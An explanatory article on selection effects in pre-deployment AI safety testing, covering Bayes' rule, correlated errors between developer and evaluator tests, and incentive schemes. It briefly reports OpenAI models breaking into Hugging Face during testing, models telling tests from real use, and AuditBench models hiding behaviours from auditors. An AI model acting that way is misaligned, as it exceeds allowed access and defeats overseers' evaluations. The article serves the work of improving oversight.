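# Selection effects in pre-deployment testing of AI systems when developers choose what to submit

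## What does a pre-deployment test measure, and what does the developer choose?

A pre-deployment test checks an artificial intelligence (AI) system for hazardous properties before the company that built it releases it to the public. For example, it may examine whether the system can help a novice make a chemical weapon or can break into computer networks on its own. As with every screening test, some dangerous systems pass and some harmless ones fail. Statisticians can estimate the rate of each error, but those rates describe systems that nobody has selected with the result in mind. The company usually has some influence over what is tested, and it benefits from a good result. This can produce a selection effect, which is the distortion that occurs when the things tested are not a representative sample of the things people want to know about.

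The *developer* is the company that builds the system and gains if it passes. The *evaluator* is whoever runs the test and reports or acts on the result. The evaluator may be a government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the US Commerce Department. It may also be an independent organisation, such as METR or Apollo Research, or a public leaderboard that ranks systems. Developers test their own systems too, and much of the testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's November 2026 article *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Outside evaluators depend mostly on access that developers grant voluntarily (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

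METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares pre-deployment testing to crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. METR thinks the comparison holds only in part. Before release, a thief can steal a model, an employee can misuse it, or the model itself can do damage. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. METR considers pre-deployment testing probably necessary but not sufficient, because a pass informs the decision to release but does not reduce the earlier dangers.

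Many of the tests are benchmarks, standardised sets of tasks that every system attempts. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one from October 2026, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI tested about 30 models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. In red-teaming, testers write prompts meant to get past a system's safeguards. Business Standard reports a related method from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which a simulated user holds a whole conversation with the system. The system fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

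A test like Anthropic's ends in a pass or a fail, but a benchmark produces a score, and someone has to choose a cutoff before anyone can use that score to make a decision. *AILuminate* (2025), which presents a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, condenses the results into one overall grade so that people without technical training can answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" Developers also have their own decision rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares the published frameworks of twelve developers. Under Meta's framework, the company releases a system at "moderate" risk with suitable mitigations, does not release one at "high" risk, and stops development at "critical" risk. Several of the other developers respond to a bad result by adding safeguards instead of refusing to release the system, and the frameworks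 typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Real decisions are therefore often more graded than pass or fail, but the arithmetic of error is easiest to follow when a pass clears the system for release and a fail holds it back.

### Two ways of being wrong

Here, a system is *unsafe* if it has the hazardous property being tested for, and *safe* if it doesn't. A safe system in this sense may still be dangerous in some way that nobody tested. The *base rate* is the share of unsafe systems in a stated group before the test. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe systems that fail the test, so at a sensitivity of 90%, 10% of unsafe systems pass. *Specificity* is the share of safe systems that pass. A *false pass* occurs when an unsafe system passes, and a *false fail* occurs when a safe system fails.

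Moving the cutoff trades one error against the other, since a stricter cutoff catches more unsafe systems and also rejects more safe ones.

To measure either rate, researchers need another way to establish the truth. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* describes the usual procedure in medicine. Researchers first classify people with a reference standard, which is a test or judgement they accept as authoritative, and then check how often the screening test agrees with it. A reference standard for hazardous AI systems is hard to find. Waiting for harm to occur would defeat the purpose of the test. Longer observation in the laboratory may not settle the matter either, because models increasingly often distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. Any sensitivity or specificity figure for an AI safety test therefore deserves some suspicion, and those in the example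 below are invented round numbers.

"False positive" has opposite meanings in two literatures that bear on AI testing, because "positive" only means that the test detected what it was designed to detect. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, defines a Type I error (a false positive) in a clinical study as declaring a positive outcome when the truth is negative, and a Type II error as the reverse. For a drug regulator, a Type I error means approving a treatment that does not work, and *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes* (2017) calls it perhaps the most important characteristic of a trial design in that setting. In a test for something harmful, such as a virus or a dangerous capability, a false positive is instead a false alarm.

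| What happens | Plain term | In an approval study | In hazard detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe system passes | False pass | False positive, Type I error | False negative |
| The evaluator rejects a safe system | False fail | False negative, Type II error | False positive |

Neither convention is the correct one. *The Headphone and Loudspeaker Test–Part II*, which concerns a test of whether people in online experiments are wearing headphones, treats headphone users as the positive cases, as medical screening treats the sick, but notes that the reverse would work just as well. It is safer to use terms whose meaning doesn't depend on the convention. *AILuminate* does this with its "false-safe rate", which measures how often an automated grader marks a rule-breaking response as acceptable. Unlike a false pass, which applies to a whole system, this rate applies to single responses.

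### A thousand systems

Suppose developers submit 1,000 AI systems for testing and 100 of them are unsafe, a base rate of 10%. Suppose also that the test flags 90% of the unsafe systems (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of the safe ones (its specificity).

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Safe systems | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

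Of the 820 systems that pass, 10 are unsafe, so choosing at random from these systems rather than from all those tested lowers the chance of picking an unsafe one from 10% to about 1.2%. The test also wrongly rejects 90 safe systems, half of the 180 it rejects, even though it correctly classifies 90% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones.

The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule. With $b$ for the base rate, $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity, the probability that a system is unsafe given that it has passed is

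$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{b\,(1-Se)}{b\,(1-Se) + (1-b)\,Sp}$$

The numerator is the share of all systems that are unsafe and pass, here 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The denominator is the share of all systems that pass, here 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82. Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives about 0.012.

In odds terms, there is one unsafe system for every nine safe ones before the test. An unsafe system is one ninth as likely to pass as a safe one (10% against 90%), so one unsafe system passes for every 81 safe ones.

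In this example, the false-pass rate is 10%, meaning that one in ten unsafe systems passes, but only 1.2% of the systems that pass are unsafe. An engineer who wants to know how good the test is needs the false-pass rate, while a customer or minister looking at a system that has passed needs the share of passing systems that are unsafe. That share depends on the base rate of unsafe systems as well as the test's error rates. If 500 of the 1,000 systems were unsafe, the same test would pass 50 unsafe systems and 450 safe ones, so 10% of the passing systems would be unsafe.

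The share of approved products that are useless can also be much higher than the test's error rate. *Is control of type I error rate needed* (2023) considers drug trials with a Type I error rate of 5% and a power of 80%, where power is the chance that a trial detects a drug that works. If 100 of 1,000 drugs work, 80 of them succeed in trials, and so do 45 of the 900 useless ones. Useless drugs therefore make up 45 of the 125 successes, or 36%. A regulator who took "5% error" to mean that 5% of approved drugs are useless would underestimate the share by a factor of about seven.

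All these figures depend on the assumption that systems reach the test without being selected. It has two parts. The 1,000 systems must be typical of the group used to work out the base rate, and the test must make errors on them as often as it did on the systems used to measure its sensitivity and specificity. Medical writing often takes the second part for granted. *Is “no test is better than a bad test”?*, a study of mass testing for COVID-19, treats sensitivity and specificity as depending only on the test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them stable for practical purposes, but grants that features of the study and of the population can shift them.

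This is often good enough for a patient taking a blood test. Patients may be self-selected, but someone with tuberculosis generally wants the test to find it. A developer with an unsafe system ready for sale may not want the test to reveal the problem. Even an honest developer affects which systems the evaluator sees through ordinary business decisions about what to submit and when.

### Five choices

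In a *submission*, the developer gives the evaluator a particular version of a system to test. The developer may be able to choose whether to submit, which version to submit, how many attempts to make, under what conditions the test takes place, and which results to show.

A developer first chooses whether to submit a system. Learner drivers who expect to fail put off booking the driving test, so the pass rate describes only learners who thought they were ready. Drug companies also choose which candidates to test further. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) cites an estimate of 30,000 abandoned candidates for every drug that enters Phase III, the large confirmatory trials before approval. Most people would say this selection helps patients. In the example, the developer's choice changes the base rate, so the evaluator may receive 20 or 300 unsafe systems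 instead of the 100 in the table. AI developers can also limit independent evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations altogether, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

The developer also chooses which version of a model to submit. Many versions exist, because the developer saves copies during training, adjusts them and adds different safeguards. If it submits the version most likely to test well, the result is weak evidence about the others. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests on "pre-release snapshots" of two Claude models, meaning copies from before the release. A correct finding about a snapshot applies to the released system only to the extent that the two are alike in the property tested.

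The developer also chooses how many times to attempt a test. The 10% false-pass rate in the example applies to a single attempt by each unsafe system. With repeated attempts, an unsafe system is more likely to pass eventually, and someone who sees only the pass cannot tell how many attempts it took. A developer can also prolong a single test, watching the results come in and choosing when to stop. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their developer runs a system on a series of tasks, records whether each output contains a failure, and decides when the chance of a new kind of failure is low enough to release the system. They point out that a statistical guarantee calculated for a fixed number of tests may not hold if the developer keeps checking the results and stops when they look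 good.

Developers can also choose the test conditions, though this choice is less visible. A carmaker can get a better fuel figure without changing the engine by testing the car on a smooth track with the air conditioning off. For an AI system, the conditions include how long the evaluator has, how many queries it may send and whether the usual safeguards are switched on. Some testers told Axios that they now get days where they once had weeks, often over a shared connection with a cap on use. A rushed evaluator will probably miss hazards that it would have found with more time. Sensitivity then falls below the stated 90%, even if the developer submits every system it has and each is tested only once.

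Finally, the developer may decide which results to show. It can make this choice after all the testing is over, so the choice need not change any verdict, but it does change what outsiders can infer. Suppose a developer's systems take ten tests and its announcement covers only the seven that went well. Every reported result can be accurate, but readers who treat the seven as the whole record will apply Bayes' rule to a selected group of results instead of all ten.

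## What does a pass mean when the developer decides which systems are tested?

In the example of 1,000 systems, 1.2% of those that passed were unsafe, but only because every system went to the evaluator. If developers hold some back, the calculation needs two more numbers: $s_u$, the share of unsafe systems that developers submit, and $s_s$, the share of safe systems that they submit. An unsafe system now gets a pass only if its developer submits it and the test then misses it, so each term in Bayes' rule picks up a submission rate:

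$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{submitted, pass}) = \frac{b\,s_u\,(1-Se)}{b\,s_u\,(1-Se) + (1-b)\,s_s\,Sp}$$

The odds form is easier to work with:

$$\frac{\text{unsafe systems that pass}}{\text{safe systems that pass}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{s_u}{s_s} \times \frac{1-Se}{Sp}$$

Only the ratio of the two submission rates matters. If developers submitted a random tenth of their systems, $s_u$ and $s_s$ would be equal on average and the answer would stay at 1.2%. The ratio differs from one when developers choose what to submit based on what they know or suspect about safety, or when they choose for business reasons that happen to correlate with safety. An evaluator may have estimates of the test's error rates and a guess at the base rate, but it sees only the submitted systems, so it cannot calculate the ratio from its own records.

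### Favourable and adverse selection

Selection is *favourable* when developers submit safe systems at a higher rate than unsafe ones, and *adverse* when they do the opposite. The table shows the results of the same test (90% sensitivity, 90% specificity) on different submissions from the same 1,000 systems.

| Selection | Unsafe submitted | Safe submitted | Unsafe that pass | Safe that pass | Unsafe share of passes |
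|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Favourable | 20 | 900 | 2 | 810 | 0.25% |
| Adverse | 100 | 300 | 10 | 270 | 3.6% |
| Severely adverse | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

In the last row, developers submit unsafe systems at nine times the rate of safe ones, which exactly cancels the benefit of the test. A customer who picks a passing system at random runs the same 10% risk of getting an unsafe one as a customer who picks at random from the original 1,000 without any test. The test still performs as specified, reducing the unsafe share from 50% of submissions to 10% of passes.

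Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found that selection had gone past that point in the market for website trust seals. Websites paid an organisation called TRUSTe for a seal meant to reassure visitors. To find out which sites deserved it, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose automated systems gave each web form its own email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, he reports that 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the other sites in a list of more than 500,000. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

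Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. In the notation used here, a pass is evidence of safety only if $s_s\,Sp > s_u\,(1-Se)$. The test in the example meets this condition as long as unsafe systems are submitted at less than nine times the rate of safe ones. If a test rejects almost no systems, even slight adverse selection can make a pass evidence against safety.

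TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, replying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. But even if every rejected applicant was trustworthy, about 4.8% of applicants would have been untrustworthy (5.4% of the 88% who succeeded), nearly twice the rate among other sites. So the applicants were probably worse than average before TRUSTe reviewed them. A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor did not measure compliance with TRUSTe's rules, which let a site send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he discloses.

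BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better in the same data, and Edelman judges its certificate to have positive but limited value. He attributes TRUSTe's survival to visitors who are slow to learn that its seal is worthless or who trust any seal they see, which keeps the seal valuable to the sites that least deserve it.

Selection can also run in both directions within one programme. *Screening and Selection* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2020) studies breast cancer screening under a recommendation to start at age 40. Women who followed the recommendation were less likely to have cancer than women who never went for screening, and also less likely than younger women who had sought screening on their own. In the paper's model, a health ministry that treated the women who complied as a random sample would have overestimated the deaths caused by moving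 the starting age from 40 to 45 by a factor of three.

### Easy cases and hard cases

The table above assumes that the test catches 90% of unsafe systems, whichever ones the developer submits. This is often wrong because some unsafe systems are easier to catch than others, and the developer's selection can change the mix that gets tested.

Medical researchers have known about this problem since 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein pointed out that a clinical study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of patients. Later writers called this *spectrum bias*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because a test really does perform differently in different groups, even when nobody has made a mistake. Most diseases, and most measurements of them, lie on a continuum. Errors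 are most common near the cutoff, where a small measurement error can put a patient on the wrong side. A test therefore looks better in a study that compares very sick people with very healthy ones than in a clinic full of borderline cases.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection. The test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study that compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If an AI safety test had the same figures and 10% of systems were unsafe, the share of passing systems that were unsafe would be 0.3% based on the hospital figures and 3.3% based on the population figures. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the choice of cases used to measure the test.

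People may select cases without realising it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that local referral practices can narrow the range of patients before a study begins. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* describes a more extreme case, in research on whether trained police officers can recognise drivers who have taken drugs. One study included only drivers whom other officers had already arrested as impaired and who still looked impaired on a cursory exam. In a laboratory study, officers were worse at recognising people who had taken a lower dose, for every drug tested at different doses, so accuracy among obviously intoxicated drivers is a poor guide to accuracy among mildly intoxicated ones.

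A similar gap appears in AI auditing. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then gave an AI investigator various tools and up to ten guesses at the behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts, averaged across tools, on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had been through a mild form of training against confession. Against models that had learned from example conversations and had tougher training against confession, it succeeded in 22.2%. The list of behaviours and the investigator were the same in both groups. Either number could appear in a report as the sensitivity of the audit. (Every model in the experiment had something to hide, so it gives no estimate of specificity.)

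Even the lower number may be too optimistic for a system whose bad behaviour was unintended. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models deliberately trained on a narrow topic, which is how researchers usually make an unsafe model for an experiment. It compared each model's internal activity before and after the training, on text unrelated to the topic. An AI agent given this comparison was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details. According to the paper, such models may not be realistic stand-ins for ones that acquire a behaviour in ordinary training. This concern applies mainly to tests that look inside a model, and mixing unrelated material into the training removed most of the trace.

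### When the developer tests first

Developers can change the mix of easy and hard cases by *pre-screening*, which means testing their systems privately and submitting only the ones that do well. Suppose the private test is as good as the evaluator's. Of the 1,000 systems, 10 unsafe and 810 safe ones pass the private test, and the developers submit those 820.

If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the outside test catches 9 of the 10 unsafe systems and wrongly rejects 81 of the 810 safe ones. That leaves 1 unsafe system among 730 passes, or 0.14%. If the tests make exactly the same mistakes, every system that passed in private passes again, so the outside test adds nothing. The 820 passes still include 10 unsafe systems, or 1.2%, the same share as after one test.

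Real pairs of tests usually fall in between. They have *shared errors*, meaning that they tend to be wrong about the same systems, so a false pass on one makes a false pass on the other more likely. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation $\rho$, which they measure separately among unsafe and among safe systems. At $\rho = 0$ the tests err independently, and at $\rho = 1$ two equally accurate tests always agree. For two such tests,

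$$P(\text{passes both} \mid \text{unsafe}) = (1-Se)^2 + \rho\,Se\,(1-Se)$$

With 90% sensitivity and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that an unsafe system passes both tests is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, so on average 5.5 of the original 100 unsafe systems pass both. Replacing $1-Se$ with $Sp$ in the formula gives 769.5 of the 900 safe systems.

| Correlation | Unsafe that pass both | Safe that pass both | Unsafe share of passes | Pass rate on the outside test |
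|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 729.0 | 0.14% | 89.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 749.3 | 0.43% | 91.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 769.5 | 0.71% | 94.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.8 | 789.8 | 0.97% | 97.3% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 810.0 | 1.2% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the outside test catches only 4.5 of the 10 unsafe systems that reach it. Its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 45%, although the test itself is unchanged. In *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) state the general rule that when two tests depend on each other positively, the second is less sensitive among the cases that the first one cleared. This is the spectrum effect again, because the private test has already removed the unsafe systems that are easy to catch.

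*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) works through a real case with almost the same error rates as the example, in which 1,309 patients took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten of them had cancer. The first round caught nine of the ten and correctly cleared 90% of the patients without cancer. The second round missed the same patient as the first, so it found no additional cancers and produced 48 more false alarms. If the rounds had erred independently, together they should have caught 99% of cancers. With only ten cancers, the result depends on a single patient, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined sensitivity runs from about 60% to 98%. Still, this outcome is what one would expect from repeating the same test, and a developer that copies the evaluator's test is doing much the same thing.

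The evidence on how far two AI safety tests would share their errors is indirect. It comes from comparisons of AI models, which are relevant because developers and evaluators can both use models to grade answers and run audits. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark another's, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's own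 company.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 figure does not belong in the table above, because forecasting errors differ from wrong verdicts on a system's safety. But the result makes it hard to assume independence just because the developer and the evaluator use models from different companies.

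Using a different kind of test may help more. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that two tests can reasonably be treated as independent only when they rest on different biology, such as a visual examination of tissue and a genetic test. Sheshadri and colleagues found something partly similar in AI. Their investigator did about equally well overall with ordinary chat (35.5%) and with added transcripts from Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through many scenarios (30.9%), but it did well on different behaviours. With Petri, it identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, Petri reduced its successes from 60 to 37. A developer using one method and an evaluator using the other would catch some of each other's misses. On the group of models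 that was hardest to audit, however, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Different methods may still make the same errors on well-hidden behaviour, where a second test would be most useful.

### What a pass rate near 100% leaves open

Suppose an evaluator has tested 820 systems and all of them passed. The developers may be very good, in which case all 820 systems are safe, and the test may never reject a safe system. Or the developers may have pre-screened with a test that shares all the evaluator's errors, in which case 10 of the 820 are unsafe. Or the test may pass everything and nobody may have screened the systems, in which case 82 would be unsafe at a base rate of 10%. The evaluator's records would be the same in all three cases.

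An evaluator can compare the pass rate with the test's stated error rates. If a test wrongly rejects 10% of safe systems, only about 90% should pass even if every system is safe. A pass rate of 100% would therefore mean that the stated specificity (the share of safe systems that pass) doesn't hold for the systems submitted. This comparison is useful only if the evaluator has a trustworthy figure for specificity, and for AI hazards there is rarely a reference standard from which to get one.

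An evaluator who sees only a pass rate has one number. Seeing the private results as well would help, but would not be enough to work out how accurate the two tests are. When two tests examine the same group of systems, each system falls into one of four cells (pass-pass, pass-fail, fail-pass or fail-fail), and because the four counts must add up to the total, only three are independent. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* counts seven unknowns for two tests: the base rate, two sensitivities, two specificities, and two terms for shared errors, one among the diseased and one among the healthy. Researchers have to get the missing information from another source.

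The easiest way to get more evidence would probably be to test the systems that developers rejected. The example has 180 of these, 90 unsafe and 90 safe. If the evaluator ran its own test on them, about 90 would pass if the two tests erred independently, 45 at a correlation of 0.5, and none if the tests shared all their errors. A test that passes everything would pass all 180. The evaluator could make this comparison without knowing which systems are truly unsafe, and a random sample of rejected systems would be enough. A pass rate of about half would fit either independent errors or an outside test that makes no mistakes, and both would be reassuring. The main difficulty is that developers would have to keep their rejected systems and hand them over.

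An evaluator could also ask researchers to build unsafe systems and slip them in among the ordinary submissions. The planted systems should already have passed the developer's private test, because the evaluator needs to know how many such systems its own test would catch. Including systems the developer would have rejected only measures performance on easy cases. Narrow training also leaves traces that may make planted systems easier to catch, so catching them would be weaker evidence about the test than missing them.

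Finally, outsiders can watch what happens after release and compare systems that passed with systems that nobody tested, as Edelman did with websites. This comes closest to measuring what people want to know, but it can only count harm after it occurs.

### The case for pre-screening

Pre-screening is still useful because a developer that tests early can stop work on a dangerous system before anyone steals or misuses it, a risk that METR stresses. Pre-screening also saves the evaluator's time. In the example, the evaluator tests 820 systems instead of 1,000 and encounters 10 unsafe ones instead of 100.

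Two imperfect tests can also miss far fewer cases than one. Pokharel and colleagues modelled a rapid COVID-19 test with 70% sensitivity, followed by a laboratory test with 90% sensitivity for everyone whose rapid test was negative. Together they catch 97% of infections if their errors are independent. Specificity falls to about 95%, from 97% for the rapid test and 98% for the laboratory test, because each test adds its own false alarms. The AI example has the same trade-off, since independent pre-screening reduces the number of unsafe systems that pass from 10 to 1 but increases the number of safe systems rejected from 90 to 171.

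Even when the tests share all their errors, pre-screening does no harm by itself, because ten unsafe systems pass, the same number as with the outside test alone. But an evaluator may count the same evidence twice. It may reason that pre-screening has already reduced the unsafe share to 1.2%, apply its own test's stated error rates, and conclude that only 0.14% of passing systems are unsafe. If the second test was redundant, the actual share is about nine times higher.

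The argument for pre-screening also depends on what developers do with the systems they reject. It holds if developers abandon those systems or fix the underlying problem. It is much weaker if they adjust a rejected system until it passes, or keep trying until it passes by chance. Where outside testing is voluntary, a developer may also release a rejected system without submitting it. Suppose developers did this with all 90 of the unsafe systems that failed in private. With independent tests, only 0.14% of the systems that passed outside testing would be unsafe, as before, but the public would be using 91 unsafe systems instead of one.

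## When does a developer submit a system, and when does it stay away?

The value of a pass depends on the submission rates $s_u$ and $s_s$, and those rates depend on what developers stand to gain. Economists treat the decision to submit as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here the evaluator) sets the rules and an agent (the developer), who knows more about the product, decides how to respond. Most of this research concerns drug approval, where a company cannot sell its product without a pass.

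### The deterrence condition

Let $c$ be the cost of going through the test, $G$ the gain from passing and $p$ the chance of passing. A developer that cares only about expected profit submits when $pG > c$, or equivalently when $p > c/G$. An unsafe system passes with probability $1-Se$, so a developer that knows its system is unsafe stays away if

$$1 - Se < \frac{c}{G}$$

*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows that a regulator can screen out every unwanted applicant by committing to a test that meets this condition.

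*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs \$10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval earns the company \$100 million, submitting an ineffective drug brings in \$5 million on average, less than the trial costs, so companies with ineffective drugs stay away and every approved drug works. If approval earns \$1 billion, submitting one makes an average profit of \$40 million. With twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective. To deter these companies, the regulator would have to cut an ineffective drug's chance of passing to below 1%.

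The AI test in the example of 1,000 systems passes 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones. If passing is worth \$1 billion, submitting an unsafe system brings an expected gain of \$100 million, and submitting a safe one brings \$900 million. When testing costs more than \$100 million but less than \$900 million, developers who know which systems are unsafe submit the 900 safe systems and none of the 100 unsafe ones. The unsafe share of passes then falls from 1.2% to zero, although the test's sensitivity is still 90%. If testing costs more than \$900 million, developers of safe systems stay away too.

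An earlier version of the paper, Tetenov's *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), explains why a regulator might want a test this strict. Good products are scarce, but almost anyone can think up thousands of worthless proposals, such as educational reforms, and a regulator can't see how many of these its current test deters. A false-pass rate just below $c/G$ protects the regulator however many there are. A regulator that believed some potential applicants had good products would do better with a slightly looser test, because it would gain more from approving extra good products than it would lose from approving a few bad ones. As the assumed share of bad products approaches 100%, the best test approaches the one set by $c/G$.

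Tetenov's 2016 paper puts this level at around 15% for an average Phase III drug trial. Bates and colleagues look at cheaper trials and more profitable drugs, and are more worried. They calculate what a company would make on average by putting a placebo through \$50 million of Phase III trials:

| Route to approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth \$1 billion | Worth \$10 billion | Worth \$100 billion |
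|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two trials succeed | 0.0625% | −\$49 million | −\$44 million | +\$13 million |
| One trial succeeds at a stricter level | 0.5% | −\$45 million | about zero | +\$450 million |
| Either of two trials succeeds | 4.94% | −\$1 million | +\$444 million | +\$4.9 billion |

The standard in the last row is looser than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually applies, but the FDA approved the drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, so the real return on a placebo is probably lower.

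### Fees, stakes and profits tied to the evidence

An evaluator can meet the deterrence condition by making the test stricter or more expensive. The simplest way to raise the price is to charge a fee. For a gain of \$1 billion, a fee just above \$100 million would deter developers of unsafe systems in the example, but developers of safe systems would have to pay it too.

A stake that developers lose only if their system fails would cost the developer of a safe system less than paying \$100 million for certain. With a stake $S$, the developer of an unsafe system has a 10% chance of gaining \$1 billion and a 90% chance of losing $S$, so submitting loses money on average once $S$ exceeds about \$111 million. A safe system fails only 10% of the time, so a stake of that size costs its developer about \$11 million on average. The developer still has to find the \$111 million in advance, which a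 small company may be unable to do.

If developers could choose how much to spend, spending alone might separate good products from bad ones. Tetenov (2014) considers companies that know exactly how good their products are, in a market where better products earn more. The regulator could approve any company that spends as much as approval would be worth to the maker of a product with no benefit. Only makers of beneficial products would spend that much, so the regulator would not need to look at the test results.

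Bates and colleagues propose tying the company's profit to the evidence instead. The company pays $C$ for a trial and receives a licence to earn up to a certain amount, which depends on the result. They call the contract *incentive-aligned* if an ineffective product would on average earn a licence worth no more than $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{licence} \mid \text{ineffective}] \le C$$

An incentive-aligned licence always equals the cost of the trial multiplied by an *e-value*, a statistical measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is ineffective.

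In the AI example, an unsafe system passes one time in ten, so a developer that passes can earn at most ten times what it paid. A developer that pays \$10 million could earn up to \$100 million. If it then passed a second test whose errors were independent of the first test's, the cap could rise to \$1 billion. But if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, an unsafe system would pass both tests 5.5% of the time. A \$1 billion licence would then be worth \$55 million on average to the developer of an unsafe system, more than the \$10 million it paid, so the evaluator would have to set the cap at about \$182 million.

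Under this scheme the regulator doesn't need to know how much a product could earn. If a company can choose any incentive-aligned contract and expects to earn at most \$1 billion after a \$10 million trial, its best choice is an all-or-nothing test that an ineffective product passes 1% of the time. The cap doesn't have to hold back good products, because e-values typically grow exponentially with the amount of data when a product works. The difficulty is getting the legal authority to impose a cap. Bates and colleagues note that even the FDA does not regulate prices or profits. An AI evaluator might come closest with a staged release that lets a developer serve more customers as favourable evidence accumulates.

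### Risk and uncertainty

A company's decision to submit may depend on its attitude to risk as well as its expected profit. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, allow for companies that dislike risk, for whom a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. One standard assumption they discuss is that a company values the logarithm of its wealth. A company with \$20 million would then need a 15% chance of passing before it spent \$10 million on a test that would bring in \$1 billion if it passed. A company with \$100 million would need about 4%, and one with \$10 billion about 1.05%, almost the same as the 1% for a company that ignores risk.

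Risk aversion strengthens deterrence, mainly for small companies. Bates and colleagues show that any contract that deters risk-neutral companies with ineffective products also deters risk-averse ones, though it may also deter some companies with good products. This result doesn't cover companies that seek risk, such as a start-up near bankruptcy that has little left to lose.

Companies are also often unsure how good their products are. Suppose a developer thinks its system is unsafe with probability $q$. In the AI example, its chance of passing is $0.1q + 0.9(1-q)$, or $0.9 - 0.8q$. If the test costs half as much as a pass is worth, only developers with $q$ below 50% submit. Shi and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to show that when a company submits a product, its own estimate of the probability that the product is bad must be below some limit. With the 50% limit here, a submitted system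 that passes is at most 10% likely to be unsafe, if the developer's estimate is sound. If the test costs only 1% of what a pass is worth, every developer submits, so nothing can be learned from the decision.

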